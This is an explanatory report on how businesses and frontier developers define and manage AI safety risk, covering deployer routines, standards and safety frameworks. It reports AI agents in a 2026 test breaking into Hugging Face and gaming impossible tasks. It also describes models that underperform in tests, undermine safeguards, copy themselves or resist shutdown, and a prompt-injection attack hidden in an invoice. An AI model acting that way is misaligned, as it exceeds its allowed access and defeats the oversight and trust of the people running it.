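# How businesses define and manage safety risks from advanced AI

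## What safety means to a business that builds or uses AI

For a business, AI safety means finding out how an AI system could cause harm and making that harm less likely or less severe. Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI, where a single model can draft a contract, write software and answer a customer's complaint. This breadth makes safety work difficult because the developer cannot foresee most of the ways customers will use the model. Customers also usually know little about how the developer made it.

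### Who builds, who uses, and when harm can arise

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work or products, whether or not it built the model, such as a bank, a hospital or a shop with a chatbot on its website. Few companies can afford to be frontier developers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Renting access to somebody else's model costs very little by comparison. A frontier developer is also a deployer whenever its engineers use the model at work.

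Deployers rarely use a model on its own. They or a supplier combine it with other software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or a link to the company's records, to make an AI system. A fault in any part of the system can hurt someone, which is one reason developer and deployer can each believe that a problem is the other's responsibility.

Harm can arise at several stages of a model's life. During training, the model learns from very large amounts of data, which can include dangerous knowledge. Developers then refine it by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and a careless choice of reward can lead to bad behaviour. Next, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before the public has access. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this stage, known as internal deployment. The developer then releases the model, either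 through an online service that it can still change or withdraw, or as "open weights", a file of the model's learned numbers that anyone can download and nobody can recall. After release, people may rely on the model in ways that its developers never tested.

### Hazard, risk and tolerance: a worked example

Risk managers in every industry use the same few terms. The example here is an ordinary business, a boiler-repair company that puts a chatbot on its website using a model rented from a frontier developer. The figures are invented.

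The chatbot may quote the wrong call-out fee. This is a hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, such as a £40 refund, and likelihood is how often to expect it, such as once in 500 conversations. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of severity and likelihood. With 10,000 conversations a month, the company should expect 20 wrong quotes and £800 in refunds. It then adds a safeguard, which is any measure that reduces the chance or size of harm. In this case, the software checks each fee against the price list and catches three in four errors. The residual risk is what remains: five wrong quotes a month, costing £200. Risk tolerance is the level of risk the company is willing to accept. If it will accept £300 a month in refunds, it can leave the chatbot running.

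Now suppose a customer writes that the kitchen smells of gas, and the chatbot suggests restarting the boiler. Say this would happen once in 100,000 conversations, or about every ten months. The company adds a filter that answers any mention of gas with the emergency number. The filter misses one case in fifty, so the dangerous answer should appear about once in forty years. Multiplying likelihood by severity helps much less here, because a death can't be priced the way a refund can, and because "one in fifty" is a guess until somebody tests the filter.

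Which risks matter also depends on scale. Getting the dangerous answer once in forty years may seem a remote risk to a single repair company, but a supplier that sells the same chatbot to a hundred such companies should expect it about every five months. A frontier developer's model may be used in thousands of products, so the developer has to take seriously failures so rare that most deployers will never see one.

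### Safety and its neighbours

Companies use "safety" alongside several other terms whose meanings overlap. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Their glossary defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. A thief who copies a model from a developer's servers has breached its security. If the thief then removes the model's refusals and uses it for fraud, the developer also has a safety failure.

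*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead separates safety from security by intent, treating unintended failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. If a fraudster persuades a bank's chatbot to write scam letters, that is mainly a security problem under this division but a safety problem under the wider definition. The paper acknowledges that misuse is hard to classify. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the networking company, covers both in one framework. It defines security as protecting AI systems from threats and safety as keeping their behaviour in line with human values and ethics. A company's choice of definition can determine which team gets the budget and which responds to incidents. The wider definition keeps misuse from being neglected by two departments that each assume the other is responsible.

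Ethics concerns what a company ought to do, which is broader than whether a system will cause harm. People could object to an employer using a system to watch its staff all day, even if the system were perfectly reliable. Ethics and safety overlap when the wrong is itself a harm, as it would be if the boiler company's chatbot offered later appointments to customers with foreign names.

Compliance means meeting the laws, contracts and standards that bind the company. It overlaps with safety only where those rules address safety risks, and Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary. A company could therefore obey every rule that applied to it and still run an unsafe system. It could also break the law without harming anyone, for example by filing a report late.

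"Responsible AI" is the loosest of these terms. Companies generally use it to cover fairness, privacy, accountability and safety, among other concerns. Some writers define "safety" almost as broadly. *Security-First AI* (2025) includes ethical standards, legal requirements, redress for people harmed by a system, and threats to human existence. Two companies that both claim to "take AI safety seriously" may have quite different work in mind, so it helps to ask each which harms it means.

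### Where the risks come from

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. People may use it to run scams, blackmail others, make sexual images without consent, manipulate opinion, carry out cyberattacks, or get help with biological and chemical weapons. Fraud and fake images are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. On cyberattacks, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The evidence on weapons is more indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help a novice make such weapons.

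Malfunctions are unintended failures. A system may invent a fact, write faulty code or give misleading advice, as the chatbot does about the smell of gas. Malfunctions are riskier in agents because people have less opportunity to intervene before a mistake has consequences. Loss of control, defined in the next part, is also a malfunction.

Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and they can appear even when every system works as intended. The report discusses effects on employment and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. A deployer will find little evidence of these effects in its own records, since a hundred firms could each stop hiring junior writers without any of them having an incident to record.

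The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from this scheme, to mean the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models, so a compliance officer and a safety researcher may misunderstand each other when they use the term. The 2026 report also concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. A deployer that treated the list as complete would miss several problems it may well encounter before the frontier risks.

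### Misalignment and loss of control

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developer and users did not intend. Misalignment often starts with a target that only roughly matches what people want. Suppose the chatbot's supplier rewards it in training for every conversation that ends without a complaint. The supplier hopes for satisfied customers, but the model may learn to make complaining difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that "misalignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, of users or of society as a whole, and these do not always agree.

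Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for the more extreme case in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

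Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. The repair company's chatbot is misaligned, but the company can end the problem by switching it off. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which society relies on AI for so many important decisions that human control gradually weakens. This could happen even if the models do exactly what their users ask.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

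People usually use "near-term concerns" to mean harms that AI systems already cause, such as scams and bad advice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists crime, false information and damage to critical systems as the areas where risks have already turned into harm.

Long-term concerns are about very large or irreversible harms that more capable AI might cause, though some forecasters expect these harms within years. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh think the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe are still poorly understood, and they argue for assessing them in advance.

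### How the question reached companies, 2016 to 2023

In September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind and its owner Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded the non-profit Partnership on AI. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described it as a forum for discussion and developing best practices. Google published seven AI principles in 2018, including "Be built and tested for safety". Digital Trends reported that they followed employee protests against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage. In its Charter, published the same year, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AI development might become a race without time for precautions.

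In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the decision as an experiment. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic researchers were largely critical and that some suspected a bid for publicity. OpenAI then released increasingly large versions over nine months while outside research groups studied possible misuse, a method it called staged release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The episode could not show whether the caution had worked or there had been little to fear.

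By 2023, concerns about AI had grown from fake news to mass casualties. That September, Anthropic (2023) adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December. These were the first frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that developers publish on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

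### The views in dispute

People in and around these companies now hold three views of what safety means. Some think it depends on how AI is used, so safety work belongs where a system affects customers, patients or employees. Others think it means limiting dangerous capabilities, whatever product the model ends up in, and the frontier safety frameworks rest mainly on this view. A third group argues that safety begins during training and internal use, because a model can do damage inside the company that built it before anyone outside has access.

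People also disagree about what to prioritize. Some would put present harms first because they are already hurting people, while others would start with severe future risks because a company may not get a second chance to prevent them.

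## The view that safety depends on how AI is used

People who think safety depends on how AI is used conclude that a company should assess each use separately, and should rely mainly on the software, permissions and staff around the model. For example, a bank might rent one model and use it both to summarise meeting minutes and to move customers' money. Somebody will correct a wrong figure in the minutes, but a customer may miss a rent payment because of a wrong figure in a transfer. Companies that deploy AI also have a practical reason to agree with this view, since they can rarely change the model itself.

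### The case against safety as a property of models

The best-known defence of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. It argues that a question about safety has no clear meaning unless it specifies the setting. Its main example is phishing. A typical phishing email warns of an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link, but many honest emails use the same wording. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including legitimate marketing emails.

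They made the same point about disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts on social media raised vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. On biological weapons, they argued that the information was already online, that the hard steps were getting materials, growing the cells and spreading the pathogen, and that most of the questions someone would ask a model along the way would be about ordinary bioengineering. This argument has held up less well than the one about phishing, because by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help a novice make such a weapon.

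If a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, the defences have to go where that context is available. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked websites. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts after the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, since an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to this view. AI-made sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. The first version of their essay also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that developers may reasonably refuse all nude images, because this hinders honest users far less than refusing to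 write any emails would. So whether a model should refuse a type of request seems to depend largely on how much legitimate use the refusal would block.

The essay is mostly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to any blanket rule. It argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse harmful requests and in red teaming, which is a deliberate search for ways a system can fail or be misused, but they think companies expect too much from both.

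### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, extended the argument to accidents and to AI systems far more capable than today's. By "normal" they mean that a new capability affects society only after companies have built products around it and people have changed how they work. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, and they compare it to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Companies and governments therefore have many chances to intervene along the way.

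Narayanan and Kapoor base their safety argument on a distinction between capability, which is what a system could do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An agent may be able to write a flawless payment instruction, but it cannot move money unless a bank connects it to the payment system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to stop capability from turning into power, and they think companies can do this without first working out how to give models the right goals.

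They also expect organisations to extend trust to AI in stages. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This describes a careful company well, but a company that fears losing customers to a faster rival may skip some of the stages.

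Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poor safety is often bad business, citing self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety outcomes. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The sample is small, with only four companies including Tesla, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator stepped in. The example therefore supports combining markets with regulation more than it supports relying on markets alone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar combination.

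Their own counterexample is social media, where competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation systems and researchers still dispute how much harm these do. After a car crash, by contrast, people can usually tell whose product failed. A deployer can ask which of these cases its own use of AI resembles. A customer will notice a missing £500 and complain, but a job applicant whom a model has ranked slightly too low will probably never find out, so the employer can't count on complaints to reveal the problem.

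Critics have mostly attacked the view's assumptions about the future. Scott Alexander, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, emphasized AI systems that improve their own design. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the main limits on AI lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argued that superintelligent AI could bring changes so large that technical progress on preventing misalignment is urgent.

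In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the argument about slow effects on jobs but not the argument about dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the two claims rest on different grounds. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but attackers have no staff to retrain or committees to persuade, so slow adoption gives no protection against them. Protection depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite automated tools that find software vulnerabilities far faster than any person can. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to rely on them, but the transition was rough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the next transition to put schools,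 hospitals and power grids at real risk.

### What a deployer does, from inventory to withdrawal

Deployers put this view into practice through a routine. The bank might plan to let an AI agent answer customers' messages, update their details and make transfers.

The bank begins with an inventory of every AI system it uses, recording who is responsible for each, who supplied it, what data it can read and what it can do. Compiling this inventory is difficult because staff adopt tools without asking, and suppliers add AI features to software the bank already owns. The law firm A&O Shearman's article *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) describes rapid growth in the number of AI uses as tools for building agents spread through companies.

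The bank then writes an impact assessment describing who the new agent could harm, how, and how badly. The assessment should include people who are not customers, such as a landlord waiting for a payment. It should also be limited to risks the bank can find out about. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses rather than systemic risks, which barely appear in one company's records.

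The assessment puts the use in a risk tier, which determines how much further checking it needs. Summarising minutes or answering questions about opening hours might be low risk, and moving money high risk. The EU's AI Act also sorts uses by risk and attaches legal duties. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly advised companies in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) to build safety into the risk tier of each use while regulators catch up. She also suggested asking whether every use needs a frontier model.

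The bank then limits the agent's data and permissions. Security engineers call this principle "least privilege", meaning that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The agent might be allowed to read only the logged-in customer's account, pay only people the customer has paid before, and send no more than £500 at a time. These limits don't depend on the model behaving well. If the payment software enforces the cap, even a confused agent can't send more than £500 at a time.

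The bank also has to decide which actions need human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against requiring it for every action, because reviewers then tend to approve actions without properly checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer systems that refer only doubtful or risky cases to a person.

Before launch, someone with the authority to block it reviews the test results and the residual risk. This person should not be on the team that built the agent, because that team will usually want to launch it. The bank might then offer the agent to its own staff, later to 1% of customers, and expand access only if the results remain good.

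From the first day, staff monitor logs, complaints and reversed payments, and the bank sets a threshold at which the software automatically stops making transfers. If the supplier updates the model, the bank should run its tests again, because the earlier results apply to the previous version.

Finally, the bank needs a plan for withdrawing the agent, including who can switch it off and who will serve customers the next morning. Companies can easily neglect the question of staffing. A bank that has dismissed the staff who used to handle transfers will find it very expensive to withdraw the agent, and may hesitate when it shouldn't.

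A Canadian case shows how much of this a deployer can do without seeing inside a model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts. The airline could have listed wrong answers about refunds as a hazard in an impact assessment and checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy.

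AI agents make responsibility harder to settle because they do more than repeat or misstate a company's rules. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that they act with some autonomy and produce outcomes that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate.

### What NIST and ISO add

Two widely used documents organise these steps. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 and companies adopt voluntarily. It groups the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means assigning responsibility and setting policy, and it includes the inventory. Mapping means describing the use, its setting and the people it affects, as the bank does in its impact assessment. Measuring means testing the system before launch and checking it afterwards. Managing means deciding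 what to do about the risks, including whether to launch, what limits to impose and when to withdraw the system. The functions overlap, and a company should return to them whenever the system or its use changes.

NIST leaves risk tolerance to the company. Two banks could follow the framework equally well and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, roles and routines a company uses to handle AI. The company must assess risks and impacts, choose and justify controls, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. It can then pay an outside body to audit the system and issue a certificate.

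The certificate certifies that the company's management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, when the auditors examined it, but not that any particular model or agent is safe. A bank could hold a certificate that covers its customer-service department while a risky agent runs in its mortgage department. It could also document a fairly high tolerance for wrong transfers, stay within it and pass the audit. A business that buys AI services should therefore read the scope first, then ask for the test results.

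### The bank's sum, and what it leaves out

An example with invented figures shows what the routine can achieve. The bank's agent handles 200,000 requests a month and acts wrongly on 0.1% of them, or 200. Five per cent of requests move money, so if errors are spread evenly, 10 of the 200 are wrong transfers. Staff approve every transfer before it leaves and catch 90% of the wrong ones, so one wrong transfer a month gets through, which many banks would accept.

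However, the errors may not be spread evenly, because transfers are harder than questions about opening hours. If half of all errors concern transfers, there are now 100 wrong transfers, and 10 get past the staff. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, so a manager who watched only that figure would not notice the change.

Errors can also happen all at once, perhaps after a model update that makes the agent misread account numbers. Sixty wrong transfers in a single afternoon every five years average out to one a month, but the bank can easily refund one customer, while 60 at once may overwhelm its staff. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, applies an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow to AI. Perrow held that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex systems if people run them for long enough and the parts are tightly coupled,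 meaning that a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Payments that settle in seconds fit this description, because the money has moved before staff can catch the agent's mistake. Delaying transfers by an hour, or stopping them automatically after an unusual run, would give staff time to step in.

The 90% catch rate is doubtful too. Staff must review 10,000 transfers a month, or about 500 every working day, to find 10 bad ones. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 999 times in 1,000, and some reviewers' attention will probably drift. If the catch rate fell to 50%, five bad transfers a month would get through. Reviewers may also rely on a summary written by the agent, which will probably look reasonable even if the agent has misunderstood the customer.

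The bank could instead review only large transfers and transfers to new payees. If these make up a tenth of the total and errors are spread evenly, staff would see one of the 10 wrong transfers and usually catch it. About nine would get through instead of one, but all nine would be small payments to familiar people, and staff would have 50 cases a day to examine instead of 500. The original calculation doesn't show which arrangement is better, because it counts transfers, not pounds. It also leaves out the other 190 wrong actions, some of which might reveal one customer's details to another.

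The calculation doesn't hold for deliberate attacks, because the 0.1% figure describes ordinary customers and a fraudster looks for the exceptions. He might hide instructions in an invoice that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and if one wording works he can use it repeatedly. The bank's best protection against this is to limit what the agent can send and to whom.

All these corrections make the bank's estimate less reassuring, but they also support the case for managing risk where the AI is used. The delay, the cap and the choice of cases for review depend on facts about the bank's business that the model's developer does not have.

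### What surveys say about business practice

Surveys give a flattering picture of how many companies work this way. In a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, cited by A&O Shearman, only 11% said their organisations were turning AI into measurable outcomes at scale. Of that 11%, over 80% reported having the overall governance to manage AI risk at scale, including discussion by the board. A&O Shearman concludes that mature governance is an important difference between companies that benefit from AI and those that don't yet.

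That conclusion needs a comparison with the other 89%, since governance can't distinguish the leaders if most of the rest report it too. Even a large gap would not show whether the governance or the success came first, because a company with a profitable AI business has more money to spend on governance and more to protect. The 80% figure is also based on about 230 people's opinions of their own organisations, and "in place" could mean anything from a tested switch-off procedure to an unread policy. KPMG sells advice on AI and A&O Shearman sells legal advice on governing it, so both benefit if executives believe governance is worth the money.

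The wording of adoption surveys matters just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, a category that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A hospital that recorded both transcription and second opinions as "AI use" would learn very little about its risks.

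### Where the deployer's control runs out

The bank can limit what its agent does, but it can't inspect the model or correct its flaws. A&O Shearman places most businesses in a "squeezed middle" between their suppliers and their customers. Testing helps only with fairly common failures. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests, the bank would need to run about 300,000 realistic tests with no failures. If 20 banks rent the same model, they may all discover the same flaw on the same day. Kornutick advises businesses to require an independent assessment when they buy from a supplier. This is sensible, but a small company may have little power to insist on it.

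Some harm also happens before an AI system has a deployer in the usual sense, so a deployer's checks, such as a bank's launch review, can't prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents on hacking tasks when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test.

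Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position in response. In September 2026 their newsletter published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in which they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still think the remedy is control from outside the model, and they argue that known methods would have stopped the attack. But they no longer assume companies will get this control right by default, and they call for more research, for better tools and for making companies liable for what their agents do.

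This is a large concession, because the 2025 guide placed the risks at deployment rather than development, and the attack contradicts that claim as written. The claim could still hold if a test counts as a use and OpenAI counts as the deployer of its own agents. The same principles, including least privilege and automatic stops, would then apply. But the original argument was reassuring in large part because many people could intervene between a new capability and any harm, and in this case nearly all of them worked for one company.

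Defenders of the view can still reply that context determines most harms, which is persuasive for ordinary business. Whether a wrong answer about bereavement fares mattered depended on the setting, as does whether a persuasive email is advertising or fraud. But even if most harms arise this way, a few exceptions could cause most of the damage.

The routine also assumes that whoever uses the AI wants to avoid harm, so it does not protect against fraudsters or would-be poisoners, who would not carry out an impact assessment. Against them, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences elsewhere in society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. They admit that the US government has organised this kind of work badly. They also estimate that restricting the most capable models would gain a few months at most, because freely available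 models soon catch up. How much that time would help depends on how quickly hospitals and laboratories could strengthen their defences.

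## The view that safety means limiting dangerous capabilities

Developers write frontier safety frameworks mainly to guard against people who want to cause great harm and will use any model that helps. Such a person may rent the model directly from its developer or steal a copy, so there may be no intermediary, such as a bank or hospital, to check what they do. On this view, the developer should find out before release what a model could help such a person do, and should safeguard or withhold the model if the potential harm is severe enough.

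The companies behind the first frameworks treat them as only one part of safety. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI set a high threshold for the risks its framework covers so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

### From a path to harm to a decision to stop

Companies use a framework to move from a concern to a decision in five steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, shows these steps clearly, and cyberattacks are a useful example of a risk it covers.

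OpenAI starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. For example, criminals might want to attack the software that runs hundreds of hospitals, but skilled attackers are scarce, and well-defended software takes them a long time to break. OpenAI then asks what an AI model would have to do to remove that obstacle. In this case, it would have to carry out most of an attack without a skilled person.

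That ability becomes a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

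OpenAI requires safeguards at each threshold. It must protect a High model against theft during development, and add safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access. It won't release the model until the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

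The safety steps depend on what a model can do because a developer can test that before release, whereas it can't test how many people will try to attack a hospital next year. But risk also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse the model. If a model crosses a threshold and no determined attacker ever uses it, the safeguards will have inconvenienced honest users for nothing. The argument for accepting this inconvenience is that the developer would otherwise have to wait for the first attack, and if it had released the model's weights by then, it couldn't get them back.

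This partly overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because many of the safeguards sit around the model. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the protections, and continuous work on emerging threats. The two sides disagree more about when this work should start and who should do it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely first on email scanners, DNA suppliers and the owners of vulnerable software, while a framework makes the developer responsible before it releases the model.

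### How a risk gets onto the list

Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It calls these Tracked Categories, and a risk must meet five criteria to become one.

For OpenAI, the risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the AI would lead to the harm. It must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the dangerous ability. It must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the event happens, people either feel the damage at once or have no practical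 way to prevent it.

These criteria exclude many ordinary harms. The harm caused by Air Canada's chatbot was not severe enough. A phishing email is not a new threat, because criminals wrote plenty of them before 2021, although a model that ran frauds on a scale nobody could previously afford might count as new. If thousands of firms gradually stopped hiring junior writers, the total loss could be large, but it would be excluded because governments and employers would have time to respond. A biological weapon that an amateur could make only with a model's help would meet all five criteria.

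Measurability differs from the other criteria because a risk is no smaller when nobody can test for it. To address this, OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, of abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as models that deliberately underperform in tests, undermine their own safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI commits to studying these and sharing summaries of its findings where it can. Some of them affect the safeguards that a High or Critical model needs, but none has a High or Critical threshold of its own. A risk that is hard to measure is therefore less likely to stop a release, however severe it might be.

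OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, on the grounds that it did not fit the criteria. The 2023 version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the removal unconvincing. He agreed that AI persuasion also needs a response from society, but he thought OpenAI should still track it. He has a point, since OpenAI chose both the criteria and the list, and a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely be able to do severe harm. The better argument for leaving persuasion out is again measurability, since testers would struggle to assess such an ability.

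### One company, two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a much lower bar than its Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If criminals used a model to shut down a group of hospitals and 100 patients died, this would count as severe harm under the governance framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's casualty threshold.

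The lower figures are close to those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet that law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI keeps both because it wants its own policy to go beyond the legal minimum in places and to change as its research advances, while a law needs a fixed definition that applies to every company and that OpenAI can't change.

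Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in documents separate from its main policy, but it has dropped the figures it gave in that policy in 2023. The policy now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

OpenAI has hardly changed its capability thresholds, even though its bar for harm is now 50 deaths instead of thousands. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers of the governance framework repeat High and Critical almost word for word, and the top tier for cyberattacks also repeats Critical. This makes some sense because the thresholds describe what a model can do, and a model that helps an amateur make a known weapon could contribute to 60 deaths or 60,000.

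The two documents differ more in which risks they cover. The governance framework adds loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The second of these includes election interference and is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand. A business could therefore reach different conclusions about whether OpenAI treats manipulation as a serious risk, depending on which framework it reads.

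### Biological and chemical weapons in three frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all judge this risk by uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Their lower thresholds are similar. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with basic relevant technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's covers a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

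*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes Google DeepMind's threshold in its comparison of developers' policies. The comparison is by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. A model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, so this wording comes closest to the ordinary meaning of risk. The threshold is also harder to test, because the developer has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed.

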